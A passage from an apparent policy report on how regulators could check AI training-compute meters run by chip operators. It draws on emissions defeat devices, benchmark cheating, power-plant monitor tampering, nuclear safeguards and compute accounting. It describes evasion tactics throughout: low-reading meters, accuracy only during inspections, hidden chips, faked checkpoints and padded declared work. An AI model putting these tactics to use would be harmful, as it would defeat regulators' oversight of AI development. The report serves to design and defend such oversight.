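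Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal on 8 October, so they had to apply directly to the Court of Appeal. Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) confirms that they intend to. Her legal rulings bind the whole group of claims, including roughly 800,000 against manufacturers whose cars the trial did not examine.

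The owners had also asked to postpone the trial on remedies, which was due to start on 26 October. Constable agreed to postpone it for the other manufacturers but let it go ahead against Mercedes. Brick Court Chambers' *Court refuses claimants’ application to stay the NOx emissions litigation against Mercedes* (2026) explains that he expected a ruling on how to calculate losses to be useful in all the cases. Mercedes argues that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

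### Writing a rule about intent or effect

A rule that depends on intent protects an engineer who reduces recirculation on a freezing morning to keep the engine running. But the company holds the best evidence of intent, and regulators learned the purpose of Volkswagen's device only when the company confessed. Courts can infer intent from a design, as Cockerill did, but a manufacturer that expects this inference can choose a less specific cue than a 20-minute timer and give the device a second, legitimate use.

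The Clean Air Act prohibits making or selling a vehicle part if one of its principal effects is to defeat the vehicle's emission controls and the seller knows, or should know, that customers will use it that way. The government does not have to prove that the seller wanted the controls defeated.

If the rule depends only on effect, the company's motives hardly matter, but a company can break the rule through honest engineering. Such a rule also needs an agreed measure of the effect, with a baseline, a range of conditions, a method and a margin of error. The English court had to consider all four years after the cars were sold, with some 10,000 pages of expert reports, and found no satisfactory measure. European legislators avoided much of this problem for newer cars by setting separate limits for on-road tests, which an inspector can check without knowing why the engine behaves as it does.

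Disclosure can settle some of the argument before a product goes on sale. If a manufacturer must list and justify every setting that weakens the controls, a regulator can reject a bad setting early, and leaving one off the list is itself a violation. The regulator still needs enough expertise to judge the justifications and a way to find unlisted settings. A law on compute meters would need similar rules on intent, permitted error and disclosure, preferably set before the first disputed reading.

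## How far the emissions precedent carries over to compute meters

Computer companies have also sold products that behaved differently under test. The best-known cases involve benchmarks, the standard programs that reviewers run to compare the speed of chips, phones and servers. None of these cases involved a usage meter or a regulator, and a company caught gaming a benchmark mostly risked embarrassment. But the company did control the low-level software that ran beneath the test, as a chip operator running its own meter would.

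### Graphics drivers that recognised the test

A graphics driver is a program that translates a game's instructions for the graphics chip. In 2001 ATI, a rival of Nvidia, supplied its Radeon 8500 card with a driver that checked for Quake III Arena, a game that reviewers relied on heavily to compare cards. When the driver detected the game, it reduced the quality of the textures (the images that cover surfaces), probably by compressing them more, and the game ran faster.

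The website HardOCP exposed this by changing every "Quake" in the program to "Quack". On the same computer, the renamed game ran about 15 per cent slower, according to Neowin, and looked slightly sharper. ATI had told nobody about the feature until then. By mid-November it had released a new driver, and Shimpi (2001) found in *ATI's Radeon 8500* that the image quality was identical to that of Nvidia's competing card.

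The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended ATI, arguing that players would hardly notice the difference unless they enlarged the picture to four times its size, and that every customer had the same driver as the reviewers. This defence has some merit, because people did play Quake III and so got the extra speed as well as the blurrier textures.

3DMark03, which the software company Futuremark released in 2003, is used only as a benchmark. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003), from May of that year, lists eight ways in which Nvidia's drivers detected it. The drivers checked for the loading screen and for particular shaders, the small programs that calculate how objects appear. In one scene, the driver then cut off the sky just outside the camera's usual view, so the chip had less to draw. Members of Futuremark's testing programme, who had a version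 that let them steer the camera, saw the sky end abruptly when they pointed it elsewhere.

Futuremark then made trivial changes to the benchmark's code, such as swapping two storage locations in a shader, that left the amount of work the same. The drivers could no longer detect the test. One Nvidia card's score fell from 5,806 to 4,679, so detection had raised it by 24 per cent. A comparable ATI card's score fell by 1.9 per cent, almost all of it in one scene, which ATI's driver had apparently been detecting too.

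Eleven days later, in a joint statement with Nvidia, Futuremark withdrew the word "cheat" and called Nvidia's design an "application specific optimisation". Futuremark explained that different chips work best with different code. According to The Register's *FutureMark* (2003), ATI's best chip used 24-bit numbers, while Nvidia's could switch between several formats but had no 24-bit one, so an exact comparison was impossible. The difference in formats might justify replacing a shader, but it doesn't explain the missing sky. The Register suspected that Futuremark could not risk antagonising Nvidia. Chip makers helped to fund 3DMark through the testing programme, and Nvidia had left it earlier that year.

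Tom's Hardware found that Nvidia's next driver reactivated the optimisations Futuremark had disabled. Changing only the driver raised the score of the same model of card from 4,729 points to 5,715. In September, Futuremark (2003) published rules that prohibited drivers from detecting 3DMark "directly or indirectly", unless Futuremark approved the detection to fix a hardware error.

### Phones and a compiler

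In 2013 a user of the Beyond3D forum reported that some versions of Samsung's Galaxy S4 phone ran their graphics chip at 533 MHz (million cycles per second) in certain benchmarks, but at no more than 480 MHz in games. Klug and Shimpi (2013), in *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, confirmed the report with a command that displays the chip's current speed. In one of the phone's system programs they found a list of benchmark names and the label "BenchmarkBooster". They also compared two versions of one benchmark, whose developer confirmed that the low-level tests were the same. The phone ran the older version at the higher speed and scored 13.9 per cent more on it than on the newer one.

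Samsung replied that it had not intended to improve benchmark results. It said the higher speed was available to programs that usually fill the screen, such as the browser, the camera and some benchmarks, and that the phone lowered the limit for certain games that might overload it. Shimpi and Klug (2013), in *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, checked this and found that the browser, photo gallery and video player never exceeded 266 MHz, and that the camera reached 532 MHz only briefly. They agreed that limiting games made sense, because higher speeds produce a lot of heat. But Samsung gave no good reason for exempting the benchmarks.

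Many other manufacturers did something similar, setting their phones' main processors to full speed as soon as a benchmark started. In October, *They're (Almost) All Dirty* (Shimpi and Klug, 2013) listed 13 devices, eight of which detected at least one of seven benchmarks. Renamed copies of the benchmarks again revealed the difference. The gains were small, at most 5 per cent in processor tests and under 10 per cent in graphics tests. The practice had continued despite the publicity in July, and Samsung's newer software was harder to investigate.

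The most recent of these cases involved Intel's compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. In February 2024 the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body that publishes benchmarks for servers and workstations, ruled that the compiler had used advance knowledge of one benchmark's code and data to make that benchmark run faster. SPEC attached a note to more than 2,600 published results and refused to publish any more that relied on this technique. SPEC did not say who found the problem.

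Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports an estimate by the website Phoronix that the technique could raise a processor's overall score for integer arithmetic by 9 per cent. SPEC calculates that score as the geometric mean of ten tests, so the one affected test would have to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10 ≈ 2.4). ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) checked a sample of results from a later version of the compiler and found no such note, so Intel had probably removed the technique before SPEC ruled on it.

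HardOCP, Futuremark and AnandTech (where Klug and Shimpi worked) each changed a detail that should have made no difference, such as a program's name, and found that it did. The German investigators who put a piece of wood under a car's wheels used the same method. It works well if the investigator has the product and can run it repeatedly.

### Comparing the parts

| | Volkswagen's diesels | Benchmark cases | A self-run usage meter |
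|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A published speed profile on rollers | A program that anyone can run | None in routine use, though a regulator might run checks |
| Cue | Time, distance and steering | The program's name, code or loading screen | Signs that a check is under way |
| What changes | The car's actual emissions | Speed, image quality or the amount of work | The reading, while the chips do the same work |
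| Gain | Cheaper equipment, less fuel, longer filter life | A score up to 24 per cent higher | Avoiding the duties that apply above a threshold |
| Outside observer | University engineers with rented and borrowed cars | Reviewers and hobbyists with retail products | A regulator, if the law gives it access |

The biggest difference is that the operator of a self-run meter controls the instrument, so it could leave a training run unchanged and alter only the number. Volkswagen had to alter its cars because California's regulator owned the instruments that measured them. The regulator's readings were correct, because the cars really were clean on the rollers. Hino, the truck maker whose engineers made up emissions results, is a closer precedent than Volkswagen for falsifying a meter reading.

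A false meter therefore doesn't need to detect tests while nobody is testing it. It could read 10 per cent low all the time. Once a regulator began to run jobs of known size, a constant error would soon show up, and only a meter that was accurate during the checks could go on misleading anyone. Predictable checks would bring a meter closer to Volkswagen's situation. Regulators therefore have reason to make checks hard to distinguish from ordinary work, but they still need to check, since otherwise they would miss even the crudest error.

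The gain from cheating also differs. Volkswagen saved money on every car it sold, while a developer gains from an undercount only if its model is slightly above a threshold. Today, an undercount would mainly spare the developer paperwork, risk assessments and scrutiny. If a law or treaty capped training compute outright, an undercount would be worth far more, because the developer could train a model that the rules prohibited.

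### Four explanations for a low reading

Suppose a company's meters record a total of 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP for one training run, just under the EU threshold, while the regulator has good evidence that the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25. The gap could have at least four explanations, and each would look different to the regulator.

The company may have used a favourable counting rule, such as giving 8-bit operations less weight. Every signature would be valid, and the meters would count the same way during an inspection as at any other time, because the rule never changes. The regulator would find the gap only by calculating the total under another rule, for instance from the model's parameters and training tokens. Futuremark and Nvidia's argument over number formats was partly a dispute of this kind, since each side could defend its own definition of equal work. If the law does not specify a counting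 rule, the company may have done nothing wrong.

A company can also stay below a threshold without any gap in the count. Ansari cites four loopholes identified by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- improving an existing model with a further round of training that is itself below the threshold;
- transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one;
- adding parameters to a model after its initial training;
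- using more computation when the model answers questions, and less when it trains.

The EU guidelines and California's law partly close the first of these gaps by counting fine-tuning. A better meter would not close the others, because the readings would already be correct.

Some of the company's chips may be missing from the fleet it reports. All the readings that reach the regulator would then be accurate, and inspecting the reporting chips would reveal no problem. The evidence would be in records of how many chips a foundry delivered or how much electricity a building used. A chip may also be missing for innocent reasons, such as a repair, a laboratory test or a delay in registering new equipment. Ansari points out that fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, so a register that starts at the factory looks feasible. A company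 that makes chips for its own use has more opportunity to hide them than a carmaker has to hide cars, because it never has to show its products to a customer, while a carmaker has to sell to the public.

If the readings differ under inspection, the regulator would find that they agree well during each visit and fall short in the months between. This pattern is the closest equivalent to a defeat device, but it could also have innocent causes. The inspection job may be short and simple, and a meter could count it correctly yet miss some of the operations in a real training run. The regulator could follow the approach Bernard and colleagues recommend for cars and gradually make the inspection job more like a real training run until the error appears.

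Firmware can have a legitimate reason to detect a particular program. Klug and Shimpi mention that graphics-chip makers once slowed their chips whenever a stress test called FurMark was running, to keep them from overheating. It is hard to think of a similar reason for a meter to count differently when an inspector is present.

The gap may also be an honest error. Random errors on individual chips mostly cancel out. If 10,000 meters were each wrong by about 5 per cent, independently of one another, the total would typically be off by only 0.05 per cent (5 per cent divided by the square root of 10,000). A total that is 10 per cent low must therefore have a common cause, but because every chip runs the same firmware, that cause could be one engineer's mistake in a conversion factor.

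A company's mistakes can consistently lower its reported total without anyone intending it, so this pattern is weaker evidence of cheating than a regulator might think. The company has a strong reason to look for mistakes that raise its total, because they could bring it extra legal duties, and a weaker reason to look for others. The mistakes that remain will therefore tend to favour the company. Its response when questioned is probably better evidence. An honest company can usually identify the fault, correct its earlier reports and show that its explanation fits the data, whereas Volkswagen spent more than a year offering explanations that did not fit.

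### Where the comparison with cars exaggerates the risk

Volkswagen's software had to keep a car's emissions low for about half an hour on rollers. A usage meter would run continuously for months, and a false one would have to stay consistent with the chip operator's other records from that time. Accelerators are expensive, so engineers closely monitor how much of their capacity a training run uses. An operator with a false meter would probably have accurate figures in its own engineering logs, where an investigator or a dissatisfied employee could find them. Volkswagen had no comparable need to record what its customers' cars emitted on the road.

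The lack of any known case of meter fraud is weaker reassurance, because regulators do not yet rely on such meters, so nobody has had the opportunity to commit it. The benchmark cases do not help much in estimating the likelihood of fraud either. In those cases, several large technology companies exploited a test for gains of a few per cent when the worst consequence was bad publicity. A company might be much more careful with a signed report to a regulator, which is a more serious matter.

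Falsifying a meter would also require many people to stay silent, including those who write the firmware, run the data centre and prepare the report. The Volkswagen case weakens the argument that one of them would expose it. Contag and colleagues found the defeat device in software versions spanning eight years and over a dozen vehicle models, and engineers at two companies had worked on the code, yet outsiders with portable instruments set off the investigation.

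How many employees understood what the software did is unclear. Bosch's documentation called the switch an acoustic condition, and an engineer could have filled in a table of values without being told the reason for them. A meter's firmware would contain many similar tables, so the number of people who work on a product doesn't reliably indicate how many would have to keep a secret.

### Where the comparison understates it

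Anyone can buy or rent a car, so the West Virginia team needed only three cars and a small grant, and did not need Volkswagen's permission. The investigators in the graphics and phone cases, one of them an anonymous forum user, could also test the product themselves. But no outsider can rent the particular TPUs on which Google trains Gemini, take them to a laboratory and run a modified job. If only employees and invited inspectors have access, the accidental discoveries that exposed most of these cases become much less likely.

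The operator can also change the meter. Nvidia needed only a new driver to restore the behaviour that Futuremark had disabled, and Volkswagen sent out revised software while California was investigating the company. But both companies had sold their products to the public, so copies of the older software survived, including the hundreds that Contag and colleagues analysed. ServeTheHome could trace the marked results to particular compilers because SPEC makes testers publish the compiler version they used.

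A chip operator could replace the firmware on its entire fleet and keep no copy of the old version. A regulator that stored the signed measurements from remote attestation would know that the firmware had changed and when, but it could not reconstruct the old code from its hash.

These two differences seem more serious than the reassuring ones. Engineering logs and employees who talk help an investigator who already has a reason to ask questions, and in the emissions case that reason came from outsiders who could examine the product.

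### What a meter law would have to define

Car regulators could take much for granted. A gram of NOx is the same in any laboratory, and it is obvious where one car ends and the next begins. A law on compute meters modelled on the defeat-device rules would first have to define:

- the quantity, including which operations count, how much weight each number format has and how to treat repeated work;
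- the fleet, including spare chips, chips under test and those held by subsidiaries, and the moment at which a chip joins or leaves;
- normal operation, which should cover training, serving customers, idling and recovering from faults, so that a company cannot later describe an inconvenient month as exceptional;
- the permitted error, with one limit for a single chip and a much tighter one for the whole fleet, since random errors cancel out.

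The central prohibition could then follow the American model and depend on a feature's effect, not the company's intent. It might cover any feature of the circuits, firmware or settings that makes a reading less accurate or complete in normal operation, unless the company has disclosed the feature and the regulator has accepted it.

Benchmark publishers have already written a stricter rule for features that recognise a test. The rules for the 52 new processor benchmarks that SPEC (2026) released in May prohibit "benchmark specials", techniques tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that they would not reasonably help independently written programs. A technique counts as a special if its trigger is something specific to SPEC, such as a benchmark's name or file path.

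Under another test, which works in the company's favour, a technique is not a special if it speeds up at least part of one independent, real-world program by more than 1.75 per cent. The test compares the median of ten runs with the technique on to the median of ten with it off. If a technique meets both tests or neither, SPEC uses its judgement, guided by a list of considerations. Engineers can therefore settle the easy cases by experiment and leave only the rest to a committee.

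A meter law could borrow this structure. It could prohibit outright any feature that responds to the presence of an inspection, with Futuremark's exception for hardware faults that the regulator has approved in advance. For other features, engineers could run the same job with the feature on and off and compare the readings. This comparison was slow and imprecise for the cars in the English trial, but it is much easier with computers, because an identical job should take almost exactly the same number of operations each time. Even a difference of 1 per cent would need an explanation.

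### What companies would have to disclose

A meter's equivalent of the American list of auxiliary emission control devices would include all the conversion factors and every condition in which the firmware changes, pauses or resets the count, with the reason for each condition. The company would also report any chips with missing readings. Leaving a feature off the list would itself be a violation, as it was in Volkswagen's application.

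The filing would also have to cover updates. A company could deposit each new firmware version with the regulator before installing it, and the regulator would keep the old ones. Companies sometimes have to fix a security flaw within hours, so the law would need an emergency exception, perhaps with the code due a few days later. An operator that used the exception every month would attract attention. Companies would reasonably want much of this material kept confidential because it is commercially sensitive, which would again leave outsiders unable to check it.

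SPEC's rules show how much a disclosure system depends on those outsiders. Testers must describe their methods in enough detail for others to reproduce the result, and must use components that customers can obtain. SPEC employs no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest, which works because a rival who doubts a result can get the same server and compiler and repeat the test. Nobody could repeat a training run on Google's fleet, so a regulator that adopted the disclosure duties without a power to inspect would leave out the more important half of the system, the outside check. SPEC is stricter about electricity. Testers who publish energy figures must measure them with independent equipment and may not estimate them.

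## How a regulator can check a meter that the operator runs

Regulators already rely on many meters that the regulated companies own and run. US power plants measure their own emissions, nuclear plants keep their own accounts of plutonium, and petrol stations charge customers according to their own pumps. In all three cases, outsiders test the meters against something the operator does not control. These tests have caught many faults, but operators who knew how or when they would be tested have also evaded detection.

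### Power-plant monitors

Most large American fossil-fuel power plants have instruments that continuously sample the exhaust in the chimney. The EPA issued the rules for these monitors, known as Part 75, in 1993 because it needed figures for a programme to reduce acid rain. The programme caps total sulphur dioxide emissions and divides the cap into allowances. A plant must hold one allowance for every ton it emitted that year, so a monitor that reads low saves it money. Other emissions trading programmes have since adopted the same monitoring rules, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025).

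EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) describes tests of a plant's emissions monitor at three intervals. Every day, the monitor measures a gas of known concentration, and its error must not exceed 5 per cent of the highest value on its scale. Every quarter, it measures three gases of low, medium and high concentration, because a monitor that is accurate at one point on its scale can be wrong at others. Once or twice a year, testers bring their own equipment and measure the same chimney at the same time as the monitor, while the plant burns its normal fuel at its normal load. If the two sets of results agree to within 7.5 per cent, the plant can wait a year before repeating this test instead of six months.

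If the audit shows that the monitor reads significantly low, the plant must multiply its later readings by a correction factor:

correction factor = 1 + (average shortfall ÷ average reading)

If a monitor averages 100 when the testers measure 105, its readings are multiplied by 1.05. A monitor that reads high gets no downward adjustment, so the plant has a reason to fix it.

The software also compares the flow of gas up the chimney with the electricity the plant generated. For a large unit, the ratio must stay within 10 or 15 per cent of its value at the last audit, depending on whether the flow figures have already been corrected. This check needs no new equipment, and an operator who wanted to falsify the flow would also have to falsify the plant's electricity output.

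These checks depend on accurate reference gases. If a cylinder's label is wrong, even a careful technician can adjust a good monitor to a wrong value. EPA's *Protocol Gas Verification Program and Minimum Competency Requirements for Air Emission Testing* (2011) therefore revised the agency's programme for checking the gases and the minimum standards for emission testers.

A plant could also switch off its monitor when emissions are high. Part 75 discourages this by requiring a figure for every hour of operation and setting harsher substitutes for plants with more gaps. For sulphur dioxide, eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* gives four levels:

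| Share of operating hours with good data | Substitute for a short gap | Substitute for a long gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 24 hours) | That average, or the 90th percentile of the last 720 good hours if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 8 hours) | That average, or the 95th percentile of the last 720 good hours if higher |
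| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 good hours | The same |
| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could potentially produce | The same |

A compute law could similarly assume that a chip ran at its peak speed whenever its meter gave no valid reading. Suppose that 1,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second had no readings for 90 days. The operator would have to add 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to its total, even if the chips had run at 40 per cent of peak and performed only 3.1 × 10^24. This would deter gaps less reliably than the rule for power plants, because a plant must give up an allowance for every extra ton, while a higher total matters to a developer only near a threshold.

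Part 75 also requires a plant that replaces an analyser to have the monitor certified again, which usually takes at least a week. The plant can use provisional readings in the meantime, but if the monitor fails one of the main tests, those readings become invalid and the plant has to use substitute values. A regulator could treat an emergency update to a meter's firmware the same way.

### The plant that prepared for its audits

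Staff at Berkshire Power, a gas-fired plant in Massachusetts that underwent these audits, set its monitor from about 2008 to read nitrogen oxides roughly 0.5 parts per million too low, according to *Former Berkshire Power Manager Sentenced For Conspiring to Tamper with Air Pollution*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts. The constant offset triggered no alarms. Before the independent audits in the summers of 2009 and 2010, the operations manager had an employee remove the offset, and the employee put it back after the auditors left. By 2010 the offset was no longer large enough to keep the readings within the plant's permit at full power, so the staff lowered them further.

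The motive was financial, since a correct reading would have forced the plant to produce less electricity or shut down for repairs, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Sentenced for Tampering*. Power Magazine's *Air Emissions Tampering Leads to Felony Charges at Power Plant* reports that the contractor that ran the plant day to day led the disclosure. The audits did not expose the scheme.

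Two features of the rules probably made the tampering easier. The daily test for monitors with a low range allows an error of 5 parts per million, ten times the original offset. A plant must also give the authorities at least 21 days' notice of an audit, so it always knows the date in advance.

Berkshire's staff controlled the instrument, as the operator of a self-run compute meter would, and they also had the auditors' schedule. A compute meter could make tampering harder by signing a hash of its settings with every reading. With such a record at Berkshire, the regulator would have seen the settings change before and after each audit, four times in two years. Unannounced tests would also help, provided inspectors can start one without first asking the operator to prepare the machines.

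### Seals and shared instruments in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. The plants record how much uranium and plutonium arrives, leaves and stays in stock, and the agency's inspectors compare these records with their own measurements. Inspectors also seal containers and equipment. Each seal has features that are hard to copy, so an inspector can tell whether someone has opened or replaced it, though it does not keep anyone out.

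In a large plant there may be no room or money for two sets of instruments, so the operator and the inspectors share one. The inspectors then have to authenticate the data, which means making sure that it comes from the instrument and that nobody has altered it. They can seal the housing and cables, have the instrument sign its data close to the sensor, or split the signal before it reaches the operator's computer. They can also test the instrument with their own radioactive sources.

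The operator also worries that the inspectors' equipment might spy on the plant. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point to several IAEA practices that address this and could be copied in data centres. Plant staff accompany the inspectors, who read the devices' logs on site under supervision. The owner can also examine a random sample of the devices for functions they should not have.

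Nuclear safeguards have had trouble with both accuracy and completeness. The IAEA regards 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant separates 8 tonnes a year and its operator measures that to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than expected, about 3 per cent of the total. Officials attributed the difference to losses in waste and errors in the original estimates. Seals and cameras partly make up for this uncertainty because they can show that nobody removed any plutonium.

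Before 1991, Iraq pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting the sites Iraq had declared. The agency checked whether declarations were correct but had little power to check whether they were complete. It later gained wider access to information and places. A regulator of operator-run meters would also need to check that reports are both correct and complete.

### Petrol pumps

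Legal metrology is the body of law on measuring instruments used in trade, such as shop scales, electricity meters and petrol pumps. Typically, an authority tests an example of a new design and approves the type, and then someone checks and seals each instrument. In Europe and many other places, the approval also covers the software, which must identify its version and protect the parts that calculate the result. This lets an inspector tell whether an instrument still runs the approved software. Inspectors later visit petrol stations without notice and pump fuel into a calibrated can to check the reading.

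In 1998 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged four men with fitting petrol pumps with chips that overstated the amount sold. The pumps delivered the correct amount when a customer asked for exactly five or ten gallons, the quantities inspectors typically used. The fraud was discovered because drivers complained that they had paid for more petrol than their tanks could hold.

The pump's chip recognised the test from its size, so an unannounced visit would not have helped, but an inspector who pumped seven gallons would have found the fraud immediately. A regulator that runs test jobs on AI chips should therefore vary their length, matrix sizes and number formats, and sometimes use a piece of a real training run.

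The drivers could also compare the meter's reading with the size of their tank. A regulator can calculate a similar physical limit for AI chips from their number and peak speed. But a dishonest operator would want its meter to read low, so the regulator needs evidence that the chips did more than the meter recorded. An upper limit on what the chips could have done provides only part of that evidence.

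### Counting the chips and subtracting the declared work

Compute accounting is the nearest equivalent for AI chips of the road test that exposed Volkswagen. Baker and colleagues develop the method in detail, and Scher and Thiergart also describe it. Both groups wrote mainly about treaties between rival countries, but a domestic regulator could use the same method and would have a court to help it get access.

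The regulator first establishes how many chips the operator has. Inspectors can count them, check their unique identifiers and put cameras at the doors to see whether any are removed. Scher and Thiergart estimated that such inspections could be ready in under a year, because they require access more than new technology.

Next, the regulator estimates how many operations the chips could have done during the period. The operator lists the work the chips did, including training runs, experiments and answers to customers, and the regulator re-runs samples of it to confirm it took place. Finally, the regulator subtracts the confirmed work from the estimate. If the remainder is too small for a training run above the legal threshold, those chips cannot have done an undeclared one.

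The estimate is the weak point because a chip's utilisation can be anything from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the engineers' skill. No simple outside measurement reveals it.

Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and that they ran for 90 days at an average utilisation of 40 per cent:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

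The company's meters and job records show 2.9 × 10^26, which leaves a gap of 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold. If the regulator knows the utilisation only to within five percentage points, though, the estimate could be off by 3.9 × 10^25 in either direction:

| Actual utilisation | Operations the fleet did | Remainder after subtracting 2.9 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7 × 10^26 | None, because the declared work exceeds the estimate |
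| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 |

The company may have done only what it declared, or it may have hidden enough computation for six training runs at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the calculation alone cannot rule out a run of that size. It can rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, if the whole run took place within those 90 days. A hidden run spread over two such periods could reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

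The same uncertainty limits how well the calculation can check the meters. Five points out of 40 is 12.5 per cent, so a meter that read 10 per cent low on every chip would still be within the margin. Compute accounting of this quality would reveal a meter that missed a third of the work, but not a small, steady offset like the one Berkshire used.

### Re-running samples of declared work

During a training run, engineers regularly save the state of the model in a file called a checkpoint. To check a run, the regulator picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, resumes training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and sees whether this leads to the later one. To check work done for customers, it can repeat a random sample of their requests.

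A fairly small sample is enough to catch crude lies. Suppose that the declared 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP divides into 10,000 equal segments, and that the company invented 10^25 of it to cover for a secret run. About 3.4 per cent of the segments are then false. If a false segment always fails when the regulator repeats it, the chance of finding at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false segments)^(number of samples)

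Eighty-six samples give a 95 per cent chance. Repeating them takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 72 days on 1,000 chips of the same kind at the same utilisation.

The assumption that false segments always fail is a strong one, and Baker and colleagues list several ways to break it. A company could join records from different runs, so that only the few segments at the joins are wrong and a random sample would probably miss them. It could submit training code that only overwrites the model with stored numbers. Or it could construct data that leads from one invented checkpoint to the next.

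Most of the known defences come from work by Choi and colleagues. The regulator can require the company to start from random values and to use the training data in an order the company cannot choose, which defeats any trick that depends on a carefully chosen order. It can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data, as real models tend to. That test takes little enough computation to run on every segment, so it could find the joins. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A random order also does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own training data as it goes, which leaves a serious gap in checks on the later stages of training.

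In compute accounting, a company can also cheat without inventing results. It could claim to have run a real job three times when it ran it once, or declare code with extra calculations whose results are never used, then skip those calculations when it runs the code. Both methods overstate the compute used by innocent work to account for the compute used by a hidden run. Regulators can look for duplicates fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues consider the unused calculations harder to detect.

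Even when an operator reports honestly, rerunning a computation does not always give exactly the same result. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and Nvidia's GPUs often change the order for speed. Google's TPUs have long been deterministic, and Google trained the first Gemini on infrastructure that it described as fully deterministic. A regulator could therefore demand a much closer match between the original run and the rerun from Google than from a company that uses GPUs.

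However, the regulator would need TPUs to repeat the work, and those also come from Google. A chip with a hidden function could produce whatever result the declaration required. Baker and colleagues suggest running the chips in a building that the regulator controls, with processors and network equipment from other suppliers, and having the company convert some of its code to run on another firm's chips. Simulating a TPU on trusted hardware would be the safest check, but one expert they interviewed estimated that it would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself, so it could cover only tiny samples.

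### What would narrow the remainder

Re-running a job also shows how fast it can run. If the regulator repeats a job on identical chips and reaches 40 per cent utilisation, the company cannot easily claim that the same job ran at 35 per cent in its own data centre. If such tests establish utilisation to within one percentage point for 90 per cent of the chip-hours, and the other 10 per cent remain uncertain by five points, the fleet average is uncertain by at most 1.4 points, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If they establish it to within half a point for 95 per cent of the chip-hours, and the rest remain uncertain by five points, the uncertainty falls to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

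That still leaves the gap of 2 × 10^25. The regulator can rule out an undeclared run at the EU threshold only if the unexplained part of the gap and the uncertainty add up to less than 10^25. The company would have to account for most of the gap with further records, such as logs of failed jobs, maintenance and small experiments.

Recomputation can be a large part of such a gap. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25. The extra computation may all be recomputation, but it could also include other work that the company is hiding. The regulator could ask for both totals and limit how much recomputation the company may claim. Banning recomputation would make training considerably less efficient.

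Electricity gives the regulator an estimate that does not pass through the chip's firmware:

total operations = energy used by the chips × operations per unit of energy

The second term is the difficult one because it varies with the number format, the temperature, the clock speed and how much data the chip moves. Meta noticed that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1 or 2 per cent with the time of day, and in the example, 2 per cent of the fleet's work is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Power readings are much better at showing that chips were switched off, which removes those hours from the calculation. Traffic between chips is another independent input, since a large training run has to exchange far more data than a chatbot does.

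Scher and Thiergart would use that difference to limit what some chips can do. An operator could divide part of its fleet into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. These groups could still answer text requests efficiently, but they couldn't share updates quickly enough to join a large conventional training run. If half the fleet were divided this way, the regulator could exclude it from the search for such runs without knowing its utilisation, which would reduce both the remainder and the uncertainty. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

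Better methods of training over slow connections may weaken this approach, which also does not cover everything that counts towards a legal total. A restricted group could still produce attempts for reinforcement learning or synthetic training data, and both can count under the EU's rules.

The regulator also has to decide how to treat honest companies that cannot explain their remainder. To avoid missing a hidden run, it has to assume that the declared work ran efficiently, so a company with mediocre engineers will seem to have chip-hours left over. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the best utilisation that companies achieve in practice, rather than a theoretical maximum, and helping slower operators to reach it.

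When doubts remain, the regulator can ask for clarification and then concentrate its tests on the suspicious building or job. The IAEA responds to some unexplained differences by having a plant remeasure its entire stock, which is slow and expensive and so gives plants a good reason to keep careful records. In an extreme case, Baker and colleagues would let the inspecting side demand that some or all of the chips stop while it investigates.

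### What engineers have built so far

No regulator is known to have carried out the whole procedure on a frontier developer's fleet. Researchers have built and tried some of its parts, mostly on a small scale and often for other purposes.

Baker and colleagues mention open-source software that can produce a limited form of workload certificate, a signed statement that a particular model came from particular code and data. The UK's AI Security Institute has also run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model on hardware that protected both sides' secrets. A regulator could use similar hardware to examine code or re-run work, but the pilot did not measure how much computation anyone had used.

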